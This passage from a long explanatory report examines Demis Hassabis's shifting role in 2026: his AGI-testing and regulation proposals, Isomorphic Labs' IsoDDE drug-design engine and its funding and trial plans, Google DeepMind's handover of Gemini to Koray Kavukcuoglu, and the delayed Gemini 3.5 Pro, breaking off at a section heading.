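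The relativity test also leaves out most of what people do with their minds. A system could rediscover relativity and still forget what a user told it an hour ago, which is one of the faults Hassabis pointed to in April. He told Semafor that "an AGI is going to have to understand the physical world", but a system could pass this test through written work alone. Passing would also not show whether the system was safe. The test makes most sense as one of several requirements for AGI. His July plan does not depend on it, since regulators would use benchmarks to decide which models to examine, without having to decide whether any of them was AGI.

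### Slower development and premature regulation

In the October interview, Hassabis also said that premature regulation can do more harm than no regulation. This can be consistent with his positions in July and September, although it sounds like a retreat from them. A company can slow down without being legally required to, and in July he had already wanted testing to start as voluntary and become compulsory only after the method had proved itself. "Premature" could mean before the tests work. A bad test might block harmless models, let dangerous ones through, and give the public a false sense of safety.

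The race that Hassabis describes makes a voluntary slowdown difficult. A company that slows down alone loses ground, so a voluntary slowdown probably lasts only while every serious competitor takes part. Companies that agreed among themselves to delay releases might also violate competition law. A government could address both problems by approving the agreement and making it binding, but that would be regulation, and perhaps early regulation.

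Hassabis's own forecasts leave little time to delay regulation. In July he gave 18 months for dangerous capabilities to reach open-source models, which means January 2028, and in October he forecast AGI in late 2028 at the earliest. For compulsory testing to be in force before either date, the voluntary stage has to begin and succeed during 2027. He seems to have understood this in July, when he wanted the new body to be operating "before year-end". His warning about premature regulation is consistent with that plan if he means a delay of months, but hard to reconcile with it if he means several years.

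### Research, policy or advocacy

Hassabis's work in this area is mostly policy and advocacy, with little research of the kind AlphaFold represents. He has not published an experiment or a new method as part of it. The July essay is a fairly specific policy proposal, with a model for the institution, a testing period and a route from voluntary to compulsory rules. The May speech, the post about Amodei and the deliberately urgent forecasts are advocacy. The institute publishes some work closer to research, but other people have written it.

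It is hard to trace any government decision to him. The US actions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models came before he published his plan, and he cited the first as a reason for it. He said in July that he was hearing "very positive" noises from the Trump administration, but as of early December there appears to be no public record of a standards body like the one he proposed. Even if the government creates one, he will be one of several possible influences, since Amodei and more than 1,000 AI workers were also pressing it to act. A body that closely resembled FINRA would be better evidence of his influence than a new federal agency, which is closer to what Amodei wanted.

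The launch of the institute is the only decision at Google that is clearly part of this work, and Hassabis shares responsibility for it with Legg and Manyika. Since August, Google has not publicly credited him with a change to the schedule or testing of a Gemini model.

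## Isomorphic Labs and scientific discovery

Hassabis can still give orders at Isomorphic Labs, which he founded within Alphabet in 2021. In the August memos by him and Pichai, Hassabis wrote that it was time for AI to "prove its unequivocal value to the world", and that the best way would be to help "finally cure diseases like cancer". Isomorphic Labs has a broader mission, and told a UK parliamentary committee that it wants to use AI to "one day solve all disease".

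It is less clear how much of the daily management he does. Until August he ran Isomorphic alongside the much larger Google DeepMind, so Isomorphic's president, Max Jaderberg, presumably handled much of it.

### What AlphaFold solved

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the sequence of amino acids fairly cheaply, but finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. For about fifty years nobody could reliably work out the shape from the sequence alone.

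DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved this problem in 2020. Its developers trained it on protein shapes that experimenters had already found, and gave it the sequences of related proteins from many species. If two distant positions in a chain tend to change together as species evolve, they probably touch in the folded protein, and enough of these clues narrow down the shape. AlphaFold 2's average accuracy was about 90%, according to *诺奖得主、AlphaFold之父投奔Anthropic！谷歌48小时连跑俩大将* (听雨, 2026). Roughly speaking, that means nine in ten amino acids were close to where experiments put them. DeepMind made the predictions freely available, and Isomorphic Labs reported in February 2026 that more than three million researchers had used them.

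AlphaFold 3, which Isomorphic and Google DeepMind released together in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules. Small molecules include most drugs taken as pills.

### From a protein's shape to a drug

Most drugs work by attaching to a protein and changing what it does. A predicted shape helps chemists see where a molecule might attach, but they also need to know how strongly it will hold on. A common measure of this is the dissociation constant, K_d. If C is the concentration of unattached drug around the protein, then

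share of protein molecules with drug attached = C / (C + K_d)

When the drug concentration C is 10 nanomolar, a drug with a K_d of 1 nanomolar occupies about 91% of its target, while one with a K_d of 100 nanomolar occupies about 9%. At body temperature, a tenfold change in K_d corresponds to only about 1.4 kilocalories per mole of binding energy, so a small error in the predicted energy can make a useless molecule look like a good one.

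Besides binding strongly, the molecule has to dissolve, reach the right tissue, last long enough to work and leave other proteins alone. Even a drug that blocks its target protein almost completely can do nothing for the patient if that protein has little to do with the disease.

Isomorphic's system for working on these problems is the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine, or IsoDDE, a set of AI models that its scientists use together. Put together from Isomorphic Labs' *Our Tech* and the company's other descriptions, the process runs roughly like this:

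1. Scientists choose a target, usually a protein that they think contributes to a disease.
2. IsoDDE predicts the protein's shape and looks for pockets where a molecule could attach. It can look for pockets using only the amino acid sequence.
3. Generative models propose molecules that might fit.
4. Predictive models estimate how each molecule would sit in the pocket, how strongly it would bind and what other properties it would have.
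5. The system keeps the better candidates, alters them and runs the predictions again.
6. Scientists decide which molecules to make and test them in the laboratory.
7. The results guide the next round of designs, including when a molecule fails.

The computer does most of its work in steps 3 to 5. Chemists estimate that there are about 10⁶⁰ possible drug-like molecules, whereas a conventional screening campaign tests between 100,000 and a billion, according to 新智元's *哈萨比斯嫡系交卷！AI用几天打穿10的60次方化学宇宙，制药业迎“iPhone时刻”* (2026), a summary of an essay by Jaderberg. The essay describes IsoDDE searching the whole space in days. To do this, the models have to learn which regions look promising and ignore nearly everything else, because checking every molecule at a billion a second would take about 3 × 10⁴³ years. The quality of the search is therefore limited by the accuracy of their predictions.

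### How well IsoDDE performs

In February 2026, Isomorphic published test results for IsoDDE in a technical report. The trade-press article *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine* includes the main figures.

| Task | Test | IsoDDE | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a molecule on a protein | Runs N' Poses, least familiar cases | 50% correct | AlphaFold 3: 23.3% |
| Predicting binding strength | FEP+ 4 | Correlation of 0.85 | FEP+, a physics-based method: 0.78 |
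| Predicting binding strength | OpenFE | Correlation of 0.73 | FEP+: 0.72 |
| Modelling an antibody on its target | 334 new antibody pairs | 39% highly accurate | AlphaFold 3: 17%; Boltz-2, an open-source model: 2% |
| Finding hidden pockets | Proteins whose pockets open only when a molecule binds | 0.17, where 1 is perfect | P2Rank, an open-source tool: 0.10 |

The Runs N' Poses result is probably the most impressive. Models of this kind often do well only on proteins that resemble their training data, and the benchmark sorts its cases by that resemblance. Drug designers care most about the unfamiliar cases, where IsoDDE was right about twice as often as AlphaFold 3 but still wrong half the time.

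IsoDDE's lead in predicting binding strength depends on the test. On FEP+ 4, its predictions account for about 72% of the variation in the measurements (the squared correlation), compared with 61% for the physics-based method. On OpenFE the two are practically level. Even a tie would be useful, because the physics-based method takes far more computing time and needs an experimentally determined structure as a starting point. Hidden pockets remain hard for both tools.

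Outside scientists were impressed, though they could not run the system. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University, called it "a major advance, on the scale of an AlphaFold4" in Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, but added that "we know nothing of the details". Jaderberg said the company had no plans to reveal how the models work. Diego del Alamo, a structural biologist at the drug company Takeda, pointed out that Isomorphic had been trying to get private data from industry, so outsiders couldn't tell how much of the gain came from better data. Gabriele Corso, one of the developers of Boltz-2, doubted that private data was essential, because his team was making large gains with public data.

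This secrecy is a change from AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind described in detail and let other scientists use. A drug company has good commercial reasons to keep its tools private, but other researchers will learn less from Hassabis's work at Isomorphic than they did from the work that won him the Nobel Prize.

The tests also cover only how molecules and proteins fit together. Human trials determine whether a drug is safe and whether it helps patients.

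### Money, owners and partners

Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced on 17 November that it had raised $5 billion. The venture capital firms Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital led the round, and Alphabet invested more money. Taylor (2026), in *Isomorphic Labs raises $5B series C months after $2.1B round*, noted that it was the company's second multibillion-dollar round in six months. These two rounds and the $600 million raised in March 2025 total $7.7 billion, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026).

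The other investors include Thrive Capital, Andreessen Horowitz, the Singaporean state investor Temasek, the UK's Sovereign AI Fund, and Alphabet's own investment arms, GV and CapitalG. Isomorphic declined to disclose its valuation, so outsiders cannot work out how much of the company the new investors bought. There also appears to be no public figure for Alphabet's share. Hassabis still runs the company, but he must now satisfy outside investors as well as Alphabet.

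$7.7 billion is a large sum for a company with no drug in trials, but less so by industry standards. Rebecca Paul, Isomorphic's head of drug design, has said that getting one drug to market can cost up to $3 billion, according to preipomedia, in *The Breakdown*. At $3 billion each, the money would pay for fewer than three drugs.

Partners can pay some of the cost. Isomorphic has agreements with Eli Lilly, Novartis and Johnson & Johnson, and on 19 November it added MSD, known as Merck in the United States. According to AiSeek's *Isomorphic Labs partners with MSD to apply AI-driven drug design to oncology* (2026), Isomorphic designs small molecules for one type of cancer using data from MSD, and MSD develops and sells any resulting drug. Isomorphic gets an upfront payment and more if the work succeeds. Hassabis has much less control over a partnered drug than over one of Isomorphic's own, because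 MSD would presumably decide when to test it in people.

Isomorphic's own programmes are in cancer and immunology. When it announced the November funding, the company did not say how many it had. It described their results as "preclinical", meaning they come from work done before any human trial.

### The first human trial

As of early December 2026, Isomorphic has not announced that any drug it designed has entered a human trial. It originally aimed to start one by the end of 2025. In July of that year, Fortune's *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs has grand ambitions* (2025) reported that the company was preparing for its first trials. No trial began that year, and the company moved the goal to the end of 2026.

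In April 2026 Jaderberg said that Isomorphic was preparing to test drugs in people. In the November funding announcement, Hassabis said the money would help with "driving our first therapeutic programs towards clinical trials", but gave no date. The company could still meet its revised goal, but it has little time left. In the United States, a company normally has to wait 30 days after applying to the Food and Drug Administration before giving anyone the drug, so Isomorphic would need to have applied already to start a US trial in 2026. Companies often don't announce these applications, so the lack of news doesn't show whether Isomorphic has applied.

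A year's delay is not unusual for a young drug company, but it is a little more awkward for Isomorphic because the main advantage it claims is speed before clinical trials. The delay probably happened because design is only part of the work. Once chemists have a good molecule, they still have to manufacture it to a high standard and test its safety in animals, and faster computing does not shorten those animal studies by much.

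### When the claim about curing disease could be tested

A drug normally goes through three phases of human trials. Phase I mostly tests safety in a small group, Phase II looks for signs that the drug works, and Phase III compares it with existing treatment or a placebo in many more patients. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a US trade group, put the averages for 2011 to 2020 at roughly these figures:

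| Stage | Average length | Share that moves on |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase II | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase III | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 years | 91% |
| Whole process | 10.5 years | About 8% |

The last percentage is the product of the other four, and it fits Paul's remark that 90% of the compounds that enter trials fail. Cancer drugs do worse than average, with around 5% succeeding.

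If Isomorphic starts its first trial in early 2027, a drug moving at the average pace would win approval in mid-2037. Good evidence on whether it works would arrive at the end of Phase II, in late 2032. Cancer drugs can move much faster, since regulators sometimes approve them on early results when patients have few alternatives. AstraZeneca's lung-cancer drug osimertinib went from first trial to approval in less than three years, from 2013 to 2015. At that speed, Isomorphic could have an approved drug in late 2029, which is also the end of the range Hassabis forecast for AGI in October.

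The company will test several drugs, which improves its chances of having at least one success. If each drug has a probability *p* of approval and the company tests *n* of them, then

probability of at least one approval = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 8%, ten drugs give a 57% chance of at least one success, and twenty give 81%. If IsoDDE doubled *p* to 16%, ten drugs would give about 83%. These estimates are optimistic because they assume the drugs succeed or fail independently, and a flaw in IsoDDE could affect several at once.

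A single approval would be weak evidence that AI had made drugs more likely to work, since ten ordinary drugs would produce at least one approval more often than not. A high success rate in Phase II, where drugs fail most often and a poor choice of target tends to show up, would be much better evidence. It would take perhaps a dozen completed Phase II trials to distinguish that from luck, and Isomorphic has not yet started any.

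"Cure" is also a stronger word than "approve". Many cancer drugs win approval because they delay the disease by months. Doctors usually want patients to go several years without a relapse before they talk about a cure, so Hassabis's claim is hard to test before the early 2030s even if everything goes well. He may reply that AGI will speed up the trials too. AI could help pick patients and predict side effects, but it cannot shorten the years of follow-up needed to show that patients have not relapsed.

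### Who runs science at Google DeepMind

Google has not announced that any science team reports to Hassabis, though his title of chief scientist of Alphabet might imply that he directs science well beyond drugs. Pushmeet Kohli was leading Google DeepMind's science programme in 2025, and neither August memo mentions him. Whoever leads the programme now probably reports to Kavukcuoglu.

Two papers in number theory, which Google DeepMind posted on 2 December, are a useful case because they are a major scientific result from after the change. They prove one of the predictions that Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra made in 1984 about how prime factorisation breaks down. Every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way, but this can fail in larger number systems. If one also allows numbers of the form a + b√−5, for example, then

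6 = 2 × 3 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5)

and none of these four factors can be split any further. Mathematicians measure the failure with an object called the class group, which has a single element when factorisation is unique and more when it is not.

This group's 5-torsion subgroup consists of the elements whose fifth power is the identity (the group's version of the number 1). Its size can be 1, 5, 25 or a higher power of 5. Cohen and Lenstra predicted that its average size is exactly 2 across the number systems that come from square roots of negative numbers. The prediction implies that in most of these systems the subgroup contains only the identity. If only the sizes 1 and 5 occurred, the subgroup would have size 5 in a quarter of the systems, since ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 5 = 2.

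Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn proved the matching result for 3 in 1971. For 5, nobody had shown even that the average is finite, according to 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026). The best earlier result, from 2000, showed that the total over all systems up to size *X* grows at most slightly faster than *X* to the power 5/4, but a finite average requires it to grow no faster than *X*. The new proof is 191 pages long. A 70-page companion paper shows, among other things, that 3 divides the size of the class group in a positive proportion of cases.

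Hassabis has no recorded part in this work. The papers came from Google DeepMind's Superhuman Reasoning team and Carlo Pagano, a Concordia University mathematician and DeepMind researcher, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026). Pagano guided Cogentic, the system of AI agents that found and developed the proofs, which runs on an internal version of Gemini 4. Google Research and Google DeepMind built Cogentic together, Faisal reported in November in *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (2026). Manyika and Kavukcuoglu lead those two divisions.

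Hassabis probably deserves some indirect credit. He ran Google DeepMind while it was developing Gemini 4, and he had long pushed for AI that makes scientific discoveries. But the work went ahead four months after he gave up control, which suggests that Google DeepMind's science does not depend on his running it. Because number theory has little use in a product, the work also counts a little against the fear that the unit would drop research with no use in Gemini, although a famous proof is good publicity for the model that produced it.

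### John Jumper's move to Anthropic

Google DeepMind had already lost John Jumper, the scientist most closely associated with AlphaFold, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis. Jumper announced on 19 June that he was leaving for Anthropic after nearly nine years. Hassabis had put him in charge of the AlphaFold team soon after he finished his doctorate. Responding to the announcement, Hassabis wrote that AlphaFold "showed the field what was possible with AI for science and medicine" (Singh, 2026, *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic*).

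The effect of Jumper's departure on Google's scientific work is undocumented, and may be smaller than his fame suggests. He had recently been a core member of the team building Google's AI coding tools, according to a Bloomberg report that 听雨 cites, so his leaving may have hurt Google's work on programming more than its work on biology. He did not give a reason for leaving, and Anthropic did not say what his job would be.

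Isomorphic seems to have lost even less, since Jumper worked at Google DeepMind and Isomorphic had published IsoDDE's results four months before he left. His move could matter more if he returns to biology at Anthropic, which has been investing heavily in the life sciences, because Hassabis would then be competing with the colleague who led the work on which he built Isomorphic.

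## How control of Gemini passed to Koray Kavukcuoglu

Hassabis seems to have stopped managing Gemini well before he gave up the title of chief executive. Google's memos record when people's jobs changed, but most of the evidence about who made the decisions comes from anonymous sources.

### DeepMind's independence before the merger

Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating the terms of DeepMind's sale to Google. *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's 2019 article for The Economist's magazine 1843, reports that he wanted Google's money and computing power without giving up control, and that he insisted on staying in London. A person familiar with the sale told Hodson that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which would give an ethics board control of the core technology if DeepMind ever built AGI. Another source said all three founders sat on this board. DeepMind refused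 to answer detailed questions about the agreement, and the text does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell how much protection it offered.

Even if the contract was as strong as Hodson's source believed, it protected a technology that did not exist yet. In everything else, DeepMind was independent only as long as Google tolerated it. The laboratory lost £282 million in 2017, when its only substantial customers were other Alphabet companies. But Larry Page, then Alphabet's chief executive, was sympathetic to DeepMind, and many of its researchers were more loyal to Hassabis than to Google. If Google pushed him too hard, they could leave for a competitor.

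In November 2018 Google took over the health division that Mustafa Suleyman had set up at DeepMind. The hospitals working with the division had three days' notice. DeepMind said everyone had agreed to the move, but Hodson reported it had angered employees in the division.

Parmy Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal in May 2021 that DeepMind had also tried and failed to win more independence from Google, and that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee the lab's future work. A DeepMind spokesperson told The Verge that the lab had "discussed and explored different structures within the Alphabet group", but did not say what DeepMind had asked for or why it didn't get it.

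### The growth of Hassabis's job

The 2023 merger put Hassabis in charge of many more researchers but made the laboratory harder to keep separate from the rest of Google. Google's products now depended on the laboratory's models, so the people running Search or Cloud had a legitimate interest in what it built and when. ITPro's *Demis Hassabis* reported that he told staff at the time that they needed to "simplify the way we make decisions", and noted that DeepMind had run its own ethics reviews until then.

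In February 2024 Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people because some were historically absurd. Olson, by then a Bloomberg columnist, wrote in 2026 that Hassabis had responded by demanding more control and had won it. The Next Web's *Google just moved its AI crown from London to California* repeats this account. The account fits the dates, since Pichai moved the remaining model-building teams to Google DeepMind in April 2024 and the Gemini app team that October. But Pichai gave practical reasons for both moves and did not mention a demand from Hassabis.

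By October 2024 Hassabis was formally responsible for more of Google's AI work than ever. If the anonymous accounts are right, he had already stopped managing Gemini, the most important part of that work.

### The reported handover

Cai interviewed seven people who knew about Gemini's development and reported how many of them supported most of the main claims. *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) cited two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking.

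| Claim | When | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis passed the management of Gemini to his deputies | Shortly after starting it in 2023 | Two, to Cai |
| Kavukcuoglu took over the supervision of model development | More than a year before August 2026 | Five, to Cai |
| Hassabis increasingly gave Kavukcuoglu his daily work on Gemini and consumer AI | Over at least a year before August 2026 | Two, to Albergotti |
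| Kavukcuoglu became the central figure in Gemini while some other DeepMind leaders lost influence | In the months after June 2025 | Four, to Cai |
| Some leaders in London had less say over Gemini's technical direction | After Kavukcuoglu moved to California | One, to Cai |

The second claim is the best supported. It has five sources, which is a lot for a story of this kind, and Albergotti's two sources broadly agree with them. Hassabis came close to confirming it on 5 August, when he wrote to staff that the models were in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leaders, "as they have been for a while".

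The claim about 2023 is weaker because it comes from two people and "managing" can mean several things. Hassabis could have stopped running meetings and settling technical disputes while still deciding how much computing power Gemini received. He may also have kept the right to approve a release. Cai's sources do not appear to have specified which of these duties he gave up.

The transfer probably had two stages, which would explain why the table seems to date it to both 2023 and 2025. Hassabis first handed Gemini to several people, who probably included Kavukcuoglu and the technical leads, Dean and Vinyals. Kavukcuoglu then gained authority over the others. The second stage would have mattered more to the London leaders who lost influence, because a single head of development, unlike a group of deputies, does not have to share power.

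Adding up the numbers in the last column could count some people more than once. If the five people and the four people were all among Cai's seven, at least two of them made both claims. Albergotti's sources could also overlap with Cai's.

### Kavukcuoglu's appointment in June 2025

Kavukcuoglu was born in Turkey and worked as an aerospace engineer before earning a doctorate in computer science at New York University. His supervisor was Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI. He joined DeepMind as a researcher in 2012. Pichai credits him with leading the work on DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games by trial and error, and on WaveNet, which generates realistic speech. LeCun calls him a great engineer who acquired rare skills in managing research, according to The Next Web.

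On 11 June 2025 Pichai told Google's leaders that Kavukcuoglu would become the company's first chief AI architect. His task was to "accelerate how we bring our world-leading models into our products", according to *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments* (Albergotti, 2025). Kavukcuoglu had already spent several months working with product teams and telling them what future models might be able to do, so that they could plan ahead.

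After the appointment, Kavukcuoglu reported to Pichai as chief AI architect and still reported to Hassabis as Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, according to Reuters. In principle, Hassabis supervised how Kavukcuoglu built the models and Pichai supervised how Google used them, but the two jobs are hard to separate in practice. For instance, if the Search team needs a model that answers in under a second, that limits the model's size, which affects how the laboratory trains it.

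Kavukcuoglu could now take such a question straight to Pichai, who was also Hassabis's boss and could overrule him. This access gave Kavukcuoglu a stronger position than an ordinary deputy, even if he and Hassabis never disagreed. He also became a senior vice president more than a year before he took over Google DeepMind, so the title he received in August 2026 did not raise his rank.

Still, the published parts of the 2025 memo concern products and do not say that Kavukcuoglu would take over Gemini's development from Hassabis. The claim that he did so around this time depends on the anonymous sources and Hassabis's later remark.

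In April 2025 Google also put Josh Woodward, the head of its experimental products group, Google Labs, in charge of the Gemini app. By that summer, other people were running both the models and the app for Hassabis. Such delegation is normal in a large organisation, but it was less usual that his main deputy for the models reported to both Hassabis and Hassabis's own boss.

### Google Cloud and the shortage of TPUs

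Kavukcuoglu dealt with Google's businesses before he moved to California. One of Cai's sources said that he, rather than Hassabis, was already DeepMind's main contact with Google Cloud. Elsewhere in the company, he gained a reputation as the more commercially minded of the two.

The relationship with Cloud was difficult because both sides wanted the same chips, TPUs, which Search and other products also needed. "Inside Google, every TPU has three suitors," said Oren Etzioni, a veteran AI researcher, in Bloomberg's *Google's own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026).

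Cloud had strong arguments for its share. By the spring of 2026, its customers had signed contracts for more than $460 billion of work that Google had not yet delivered. One of those customers was Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Gemini. Google agreed to supply Anthropic with five gigawatts of TPU capacity over five years and up to one million of Google's newest chips, according to The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity*. (Companies measure data centres by the electricity they can use, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) Google would earn money from the deal and from its investment of up to $40 billion in Anthropic, but Gemini's developers could not use the capacity promised to Anthropic.

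A source told CNBC that Google divides its computing power among research, products and Cloud customers years in advance, although priorities can change with little notice, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages*. Google told Bloomberg that it had a "rigorous, ongoing process" for putting computing power where it mattered most. Pichai has said the company's leaders make sure Google DeepMind has what it needs to build its best models.

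That assurance applies better to Gemini than to the rest of the laboratory's research. Andrew Dai, who left Google to found a startup, told Bloomberg that Google had paused some research projects for about three months because of a large training run in 2024, and that some people abandoned their work. Researchers who wanted more chips often chose short-term questions that might improve the next version of Gemini. Gemini was already crowding out other work while Hassabis was chief executive, before Kavukcuoglu took over.

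Cai reported that Cloud's leaders expected his promotion to ease the tension, which is a little surprising because the head of Gemini has every reason to ask for more chips. Perhaps they thought he would use fewer on research unrelated to products, or would at least understand what it costs Google to turn a customer away. His direct line to Pichai could also help settle disputes faster. But none of this would produce more chips, and a faster decision could still go against Cloud.

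### Sergey Brin's influence

Brin stepped back from daily work at Google in late 2019 and later said he had felt himself "spiraling" in retirement. After ChatGPT appeared, he became involved in the company's AI work again. Hassabis told Fortune (2026) in February that Brin had been "in the weeds, programming", and that his return had been "fantastic" to see. He also credited the founders with helping secure resources for training large models.

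That April, Brin urged hundreds of Google DeepMind employees at a staff meeting to move faster. Anthropic had just previewed Claude Mythos, which was well ahead of Google's models. One person described the meeting to Cai, and two people said that in recent months Brin had told key staff to commit fully to Gemini. Google declined to answer Reuters' questions about his involvement.

Only one of Cai's sources reported Brin's push for AI that improves itself. The idea is that a model that can write code and run experiments can help build its successor, which can then do the same job better. This appeals to a company that is behind because a small lead in such work could grow with each new model. The experiments also take a lot of computing power, on the same chips that Gemini, Search and Cloud need. Brin could push for this without an executive title because few managers at Google would lightly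 ignore a founder.

Brin backed Kavukcuoglu, according to a single source. The two men have since worked at neighbouring desks in Mountain View, according to the Financial Times, which spoke to a dozen people familiar with Google and concluded that the change had strengthened Brin's influence. OODA Loop's *Google's AI shake-up boosts Brin as DeepMind's Hassabis steps aside* reports the newspaper's findings.

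Pichai made both appointments, and Kavukcuoglu, who was already supervising the models, was an obvious candidate. Sitting next to a founder is probably useful, but it doesn't show that Brin chose Kavukcuoglu for the job. There appears to be no public account of what Brin said to Pichai about either decision.

### London and California

Kavukcuoglu moved from London to Mountain View in 2025 as part of his appointment as chief AI architect. Workers in London told Fortune of a constant "background pressure" as things moved to California, and one engineer said Google had been slowly shifting reporting lines away from Hassabis. Other engineers worried that losing him would break down the "firewall" between the laboratory and its parent company (*Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis*, 2026).

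Google denies that power was moving to California, and its spokesperson said that London remained central. The laboratory's new offices in London, called Platform 37, are some evidence for this. Ahmed (2026), in *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower*, reported in April that Hassabis was very happy to stay in London.

Google's denial is hard to accept for Gemini, though, because Kavukcuoglu has the final say and works in California. That would be true even if Google kept all its London researchers. The denial is more plausible for research outside Gemini, where London teams might continue to choose their own projects, but the anonymous sources say much less about that.

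Most of the shift from London to California also happened before August 2026. Kavukcuoglu had been in Mountain View for about a year by then, and the announcement did not require him or Hassabis to move. The shift partly reversed the effect of the 2023 merger, which had put a chief executive in London over work that Google Brain staff had previously run from America.

### Whether August only made it official

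Peers wrote in The Information that the August change made little practical difference. Hassabis's biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, also saw it as making an existing arrangement official. Nolan described it on the day as "formalizing a shift away from day-to-day management".

This reading explains why Kavukcuoglu, who already knew the work, could take over at once, and why the leaders could plausibly tell staff on 6 August that daily life at the laboratory would stay the same. It also explains why Hassabis described Gemini's management as something he had handed over long before.

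Peers goes too far, however, in treating the change as almost meaningless. A chief executive can take back a job he has delegated, so until August Hassabis could have stepped in if he disliked how Kavukcuoglu was running Gemini, though Pichai might have stopped him. Now he can only give advice. Hassabis was also one of Kavukcuoglu's two bosses, and Kavukcuoglu no longer needs his approval for anything he does as head of the models. A formal power can matter even when nobody has used it for a year, because people consider it when they decide what to propose.

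This reading also doesn't explain the timing. If the arrangement had worked for more than a year, Google could have left it alone, or made it official when Kavukcuoglu became chief AI architect in June 2025. It had a better opportunity that November, when Gemini 3 briefly overtook its competitors and Hassabis could have stepped back after a success. Google announced the change when its flagship model was two months late. The delay may have forced the decision, but Hassabis's belief that AGI was close could also have made him want to leave management that summer.

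## The delayed Gemini models and the Gemini 4 releases

The delayed flagship model was Gemini 3.5 Pro. Google sells most Gemini models as either Flash, which is small, fast and cheap, or Pro, which is larger and more capable. In May 2026 Pichai said 3.5 Pro would arrive in June. Google apparently never released it, and its next large model was Gemini 4 Argon, which came out at the end of September.

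### From Gemini 3 to Gemini 4

After Gemini 3's brief lead in November 2025, Gemini 3.1 Pro led a widely used ranking in February 2026, four points ahead of Anthropic's best model, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Google then went more than seven months without releasing a Gemini model above the Flash class. It did release many Flash models, including four main versions between May and September, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026).

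| Date | Models Google released | What happened to 3.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | |
| 19 May | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Pichai promised it for June |
| End of June | | Google missed the June date |
| Mid-July | | Google missed a second date |
| 21 July | Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.5 Flash Cyber | Still in testing |
| About 12 August | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Still in testing or already abandoned |
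| 2 September | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google's website still said "coming soon" |
| 30 September | Gemini 4 Argon, for selected users | Still unreleased |

Nolan wrote that 3.5 Pro missed three deadlines, but she gave dates for only two. The third may be the May conference, since Android Authority reported that many people had expected Google to unveil the model there.

The best evidence that 3.5 Pro never came out is a comparison by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Its *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) compared Argon with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was still Google's previous model above the Flash class. Google does not seem to have announced a cancellation. The research firm SemiAnalysis said on 11 August that Google might have shelved the model and might promote Gemini 4 early to fill the gap, according to IT之家's *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026). A version had appeared in July on Arena, a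 site where people compare models, but it was gone after 30 minutes, and one user who found it had time for only one test.

### How far behind Google was in August

Most claims about Google's position rely on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines the results of several tests into one score. Version 4.0 had four equally weighted categories, according to The Decoder:

index = (agents + programming + scientific reasoning + general) / 4

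A model that trails by 20 points in programming and matches its rivals elsewhere therefore trails by only 5 points overall. But weak programming tends to lower the overall score by more than that, because many agent tasks also involve writing code. The company has since changed the categories. The index leaves out some things Google does well, such as generating video, where Pichai considers Google to be at the frontier.

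Scores from different versions of the index are not comparable. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 57 in February and 30 in September, mainly because Artificial Analysis had made the tests harder.

On 10 August Nolan quoted Micah Hill-Smith, the chief executive of Artificial Analysis, as saying that Google's strongest released model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, was behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories. That put Google sixth or seventh among laboratories, while SemiAnalysis ranked it eighth. On 4 September, two days after the release of 3.8 Flash, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Google seventh. Shao ranked 3.8 Flash tenth among individual models, which is consistent with Google being seventh because one laboratory can have several models on the list.

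Later in September, 3.8 Flash was 12 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which scored 53. Much of that gap may reflect the absence of a Pro model, since 3.8 Flash was Google's small model and Astra was OpenAI's largest.

Coding was the biggest weakness. On Terminal-Bench 4, which tests agents on command-line tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded about 4% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 59%. The Flash models were improving quickly, though. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 49% on DeepSWE, a test of modifying existing software, up from 37% for 3.5 Flash, according to InternetUA's *Google знову відклала Gemini 3.5 Pro* (2026). By September, 3.8 Flash passed about 74% of runs on a newer version of that test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did equally well but cost $11.84 per task, compared with $2.36 for 3.8 Flash.

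### Why Gemini 3.5 Pro was late

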